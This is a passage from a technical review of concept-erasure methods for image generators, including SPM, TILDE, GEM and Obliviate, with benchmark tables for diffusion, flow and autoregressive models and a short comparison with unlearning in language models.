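SPM changed the other concepts far less than ESD did, but it also erased Snoopy much less thoroughly. Weaker erasure can't fully explain the smaller changes, since concept ablation erased less than SPM and changed the other concepts more. SPM still changed Pikachu less than ESD did when the researchers erased Snoopy, Mickey and Spongebob together, with an FID of 33 compared with 137 for ESD.

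Other groups report less favourable results for SPM. In the SEE benchmark, it preserved retained concepts no better than ESD, and in tests by Farashah and colleagues it did little against prompts designed to get past safety measures. The gate may be partly responsible, because such prompts often avoid the target's name.

Each adapter also adds 0.15 seconds per image, so with 20 targets an image takes six seconds instead of three. *Erasing Without Collateral Damage* (2026) reports smaller changes for a newer method, CARE, with FIDs between 2 and 7.5 on the same retained concepts. But when CARE erased Snoopy and Mickey together, it removed Mickey less thoroughly than the method it was meant to improve on.

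### TILDE and the model that never saw the concept

Most erasure losses specify what the model should stop doing, but not how it should otherwise behave. In *TILDE*, George, Murata and colleagues (2026), the group behind LACU, define the ideal result as a model trained from scratch without the target's images. Since training one for every request is impractical, they look for the smallest change to the original model's output that makes the target rare.

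Let $E(x)$ measure how strongly image $x$ shows the target. Among all distributions that keep the average of $E$ below a limit, the one closest to the original in KL divergence is

$$p^*(x\,|\,y) = \frac{p_{\text{orig}}(x\,|\,y)\,e^{-\beta E(x)}}{Z(y)}$$

where $y$ is the prompt, $\beta$ sets the strength and $Z(y)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose the original model answers "a cartoon character" with Pikachu in 40% of images, Mickey in 45% and Snoopy in 15%. If the penalty removes Pikachu completely and ignores the others, Mickey rises to 75% and Snoopy to 25%. Their ratio stays at three to one.

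George and colleagues use this target as an approximation to retraining, but a newly trained model wouldn't necessarily produce it. The formula describes the smallest sufficient change to the original model. If 98% of the images for the prompt "Pikachu" show Pikachu, the formula builds the new output entirely from the other 2%, which may be odd failures. A model that had never seen Pikachu could respond quite differently.

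To calculate $E$, TILDE measures an image's CLIP similarity to descriptions of the target. Below a threshold $E$ is zero, and above it $E$ rises exponentially. Training then has to turn this penalty on finished images into changes at every denoising step. TILDE does so by requiring

$$\frac{P_{\text{edit}}(z_{t-1}\,|\,z_t,y)}{P_{\text{orig}}(z_{t-1}\,|\,z_t,y)} = \frac{F_{t-1}(z_{t-1},y)}{F_t(z_t,y)}$$

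The quantity $F$ is large for a latent that usually leads to harmless images and small for one that usually leads to the target. When the ratios of $F$ between successive steps are multiplied over the whole run, the intermediate values cancel, leaving the penalty on the finished image. In practice, a second network learns the gradient of $\log F$, while small adapters in the U-Net's attention layers learn the edit.

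George and colleagues compared TILDE with ten other methods on Stable Diffusion 1.5, using a vision-language model as the verifier. The original model's accuracy was 89%. These are the results for four of the methods, with "kept" referring to accuracy on related concepts:

| Method | Objects removed, kept | Characters removed, kept | Styles removed, kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESD-x | 77%, 58% | 98%, 23% | 70%, 71% |
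| UCE | 62%, 87% | 92%, 57% | 29%, 93% |
| Concept ablation | 61%, 91% | 97%, 59% | 86%, 72% |
| TILDE | 97%, 72% | 99%, 64% | 88%, 76% |

In this comparison, TILDE best balances removing target concepts with keeping neighbouring ones, but its lead over concept ablation is small for characters and styles. For objects, it removed many more targets than concept ablation but kept fewer neighbours.

TILDE needs the threshold to preserve other concepts. With the threshold, it removed Pikachu from 99% of images and kept 76% accuracy on related concepts and 88% on general prompts. Removing the threshold lowered these accuracies to 8% and 49%, because every image then received some penalty. Training the model only to avoid Pikachu as reliably as possible left 33% accuracy on general prompts, which George and colleagues attribute to the model converging on a few safe pictures. Adding prompts for related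 concepts to the training raised accuracy on those concepts from 76% to 84%, so retained prompts still help when the threshold is used. The adapters still process every prompt, which George and colleagues acknowledge causes some damage.

They also used a score called FADE to try to measure how close each model came to one trained without the target. FADE adds the KL divergences between the two models in both directions, so lower is better. For styles, TILDE had the best score, 130, but the other scores are hard to trust. UCE scored 138 although it removed only 29% of the targets. Scissorhands scored 150, better than ESD-x's 200, although its FID was 171 and it drew only 30% of general prompts correctly.

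### Diffusion transformers and flow models

By 2026, the leading open image generators had largely stopped using U-Nets. Grebe and colleagues call Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX the state of the art among open models. Both use a diffusion transformer, which processes the image as a sequence of patches without shrinking and enlarging it. *Obliviate* notes renewed interest in autoregressive image models but considers them less mature. It also reports that concept erasure is already used in major releases such as FLUX.2. Less is public about the design of closed generators.

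FLUX and Stable Diffusion 3.5 are also flow models. In training, they mix noise $x_0$ and an image $x_1$ along a straight line,

$$x_t = t\,x_1 + (1-t)\,x_0$$

and learn to predict the velocity $x_1 - x_0$ instead of the noise. ESD's target carries over if velocities replace the noise estimates, as *EraseAnything++* (2026) shows. In its experience, plain fine-tuning with this loss still fails to preserve many other concepts, especially artistic styles and complex relationships, so it adds a retain term based on concepts that a language model suggests.

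Methods that edit cross-attention are harder to transfer. In these transformers, text and image positions attend to each other in joint layers, so no separate matrices take a fixed set of text vectors as input. Even so, when Grebe and colleagues adapted UCE to FLUX, it almost completely removed particular people and characters, although it left nudity in 73 of 100 images from simple prompts, compared with 77 before the edit. This result suggests that *What Concepts Lie Within?* (2026) is too sweeping in concluding that joint attention makes methods for redirecting a concept ineffective.

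Grebe and colleagues also measured retention by checking, after erasing each of four targets separately, whether the model could still generate three other celebrities or three other characters. With every method, the target appeared in at most 8 of 100 images after erasure. The original model generated every retained concept correctly.

| Target erased from FLUX | ESD | UCE | EraseFlow | GEM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
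| Albert Einstein | 55% | 77% | 58% | 83% |
| Angela Merkel | 68% | 73% | 17% | 75% |
| Stitch | 92% | 95% | 86% | 93% |
| Son Goku | 71% | 95% | 68% | 77% |

Erasing a concept from a transformer also makes the model worse at drawing related concepts, by amounts that vary with the target and the method. After GEM erased Son Goku, the model drew Naruto, another anime character, in only 34% of images. On Stable Diffusion 3, erasing Stitch left 83% of retained characters recognisable with ESD, 90% with GEM and 31% with EraseFlow.

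GEM, the researchers' own method, trains the model to move towards the original's velocity for a safe prompt and away from its velocity for the target. If $d_{\text{safe}}$ and $d_{\text{target}}$ are the distances to the two, the loss is

$$L = \max(0,\ d_{\text{safe}} - \eta\,d_{\text{target}})$$

At $\eta = 1$, GEM's loss reaches zero, and training stops changing the model, as soon as the model's output is closer to the safe velocity than to the target's. ESD's loss reaches zero only when the output matches a fixed target output. This difference may help GEM preserve other concepts, though GEM, unlike ESD, also trains only on the first five or ten steps.

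Wang and colleagues provide the closest comparison between architectures, because they applied ESD to both SDXL, which has a U-Net, and FLUX, which has a transformer. On SDXL, neighbours scored 91 for cat, 85 for castle and 77 for dog, about twice as high as on FLUX. The edits may have differed in strength, so this doesn't prove that transformers are more fragile.

They also looked for overlap between concepts in the text encoders. Nine of ten concepts overlapped with others in SDXL's CLIP vectors. They found no measurable overlap for any of five targets in the vectors from FLUX's T5 encoder, but erasing those targets still damaged neighbouring concepts. The overlap that causes this damage can therefore arise inside the denoiser, whatever its architecture.

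Erasure can also damage FLUX without removing much of the target concept. When Zhang and colleagues used ESD to erase guns, knives and drugs, 78% of images still showed them, but FID rose from 40 to 56. With concept ablation, 90% of images still showed them and FID rose to 72. *A Unified Framework for Diffusion Model Unlearning with f-Divergence* (2025) found that shorter fine-tuning on FLUX and Stable Diffusion 3 better preserved other concepts and image quality, which fits the experiments on parameter drift.

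Steering avoids training on these models as well. *Differential Vector Erasure* (2026), or DVE, uses the difference between the velocities for the target and for an anchor. According to *FlowErase-OPD* (2026), DVE corrects the model's velocity only when that velocity points towards the target. DVE's tests on FLUX cover ten groups of three objects, such as church, golf ball and English springer. On average, the targets remained in 3% of images with DVE, 2% with concept ablation and 23% with ESD, while accuracy on other objects was 72%, 61% and 69%. But for the group of chain saw, French horn and cassette player, DVE's accuracy on other objects was only 61%, compared with 77% for concept ablation.

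### Autoregressive image models

An autoregressive image model has no denoising steps. It represents an image as a sequence of tokens, each standing for a small visual pattern, and picks them one after another:

$$p(x\,|\,c) = \prod_{k=1}^{N} p(x_k\,|\,x_1,\dots,x_{k-1},c)$$

Before picking each token, the model scores every possible token. *Obliviate* applies ESD's formula to these scores instead of to noise estimates.

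A direct translation of ESD fails because it computes the scores for the concept prompt and the empty prompt on different unfinished pictures. Once those pictures contain different tokens, the scores differ for reasons unrelated to the concept. Training on this difference ruined the model's pictures before it erased anything. *Obliviate* therefore generates one picture with the target prompt and computes both sets of scores on it, which isolates the effect of the prompt.

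The loss also differs. Many image tokens are nearly interchangeable, so *Obliviate* trains the model to match the whole probability distribution over tokens instead of picking a single correct one. On the Liquid model, training on single tokens raised FID from 14.2 to 23.2, while matching the distributions raised it only to 15.4.

The main nudity test used Ring-A-Bell, a set of prompts designed to get past safety measures, and computed FID on 10,000 ordinary prompts:

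| Model and method | Images with nudity, before and after | FID, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Liquid, *Obliviate* | 92%, 3% | 14.2, 15.4 |
| Emu3-Gen, *Obliviate* | 82%, 12% | 12.1, 15.3 |
| Janus-Pro, *Obliviate* | 56%, 1% | 12.4, 12.3 |
| Janus-Pro, EAR | 56%, 12% | 12.4, 31.6 |

EAR, an earlier fine-tuning method for autoregressive models, had a much higher FID on the same model, which again shows how strongly side effects depend on the training recipe. A version of SLD for autoregressive models also raised FID, to 18.3 on Janus-Pro, and left nudity in 22% of images.

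FID again missed part of the damage when *Obliviate* erased up to five object classes from Janus-Pro. FID and CLIP score hardly changed, but the GenEval score fell from 79 to about 75. Erasure was complete for one or two classes, but with five, the classes still appeared in 48% of images. These tests don't check neighbouring concepts separately, so they could easily miss the kind of loss researchers found in FLUX.

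### Language models

Language models also choose tokens in sequence, and researchers remove knowledge from them with similar methods, several of which *Obliviate* lists. Some rewrite facts in closed form, as UCE does with concepts. RMU pushes the activations linked to unwanted knowledge towards random noise. ELM, like ESD, trains an edited copy of the model against a frozen one.

Removing knowledge from a language model poses the same basic difficulty as erasing a concept from a diffusion model, because the same weights are used for many topics. The theorem by Chen and colleagues on conflicting gradients depends only on the two losses, so it applies to both text and image models. A retain term can also work the same way, with ordinary text in place of ordinary captions.

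The errors behave differently, however. A language model doesn't revise a token once it has chosen it, while a diffusion model reworks the whole image at every step and can sometimes repair an early deviation. For any model that picks tokens in sequence, the divergence between the original output distribution $p$ and the edited one $\hat p$ is exactly the sum of the average divergences at each token:

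$$\text{KL}(p\,\Vert\,\hat p) = \sum_{k=1}^{N}\mathbb{E}\left[\text{KL}\big(p(x_k|x_{<k})\,\Vert\,\hat p(x_k|x_{<k})\big)\right]$$

$x_{<k}$ stands for all the tokens before position $k$. An average of 0.001 per token adds up to a total of 1 across 1,000 tokens. In a diffusion model, the corresponding sum over denoising steps is only an upper limit, because the finished image does not include the earlier latents.

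The same divergence can also matter more in text. Swapping one image token for a similar one may be invisible, but changing a single digit or the word "not" can make a sentence false. But *Obliviate* points out that image tokens make sense only together, so it is harder to tell which of them carry the concept. It argues that methods for language models therefore don't transfer directly to autoregressive image models.

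Janus-Pro both generates images and answers questions about them, so it allows a limited comparison of how erasure affects the two abilities. POPE tests whether a model can tell which objects are in a picture. After *Obliviate* erased the object classes, Janus-Pro's POPE score stayed between 87.5 and 87.8, while its GenEval score for image generation fell. Janus-Pro encodes images separately for the two tasks, which may be why its answers didn't get worse. POPE includes only simple questions about objects, so it doesn't measure whether the model became worse at writing or reasoning.
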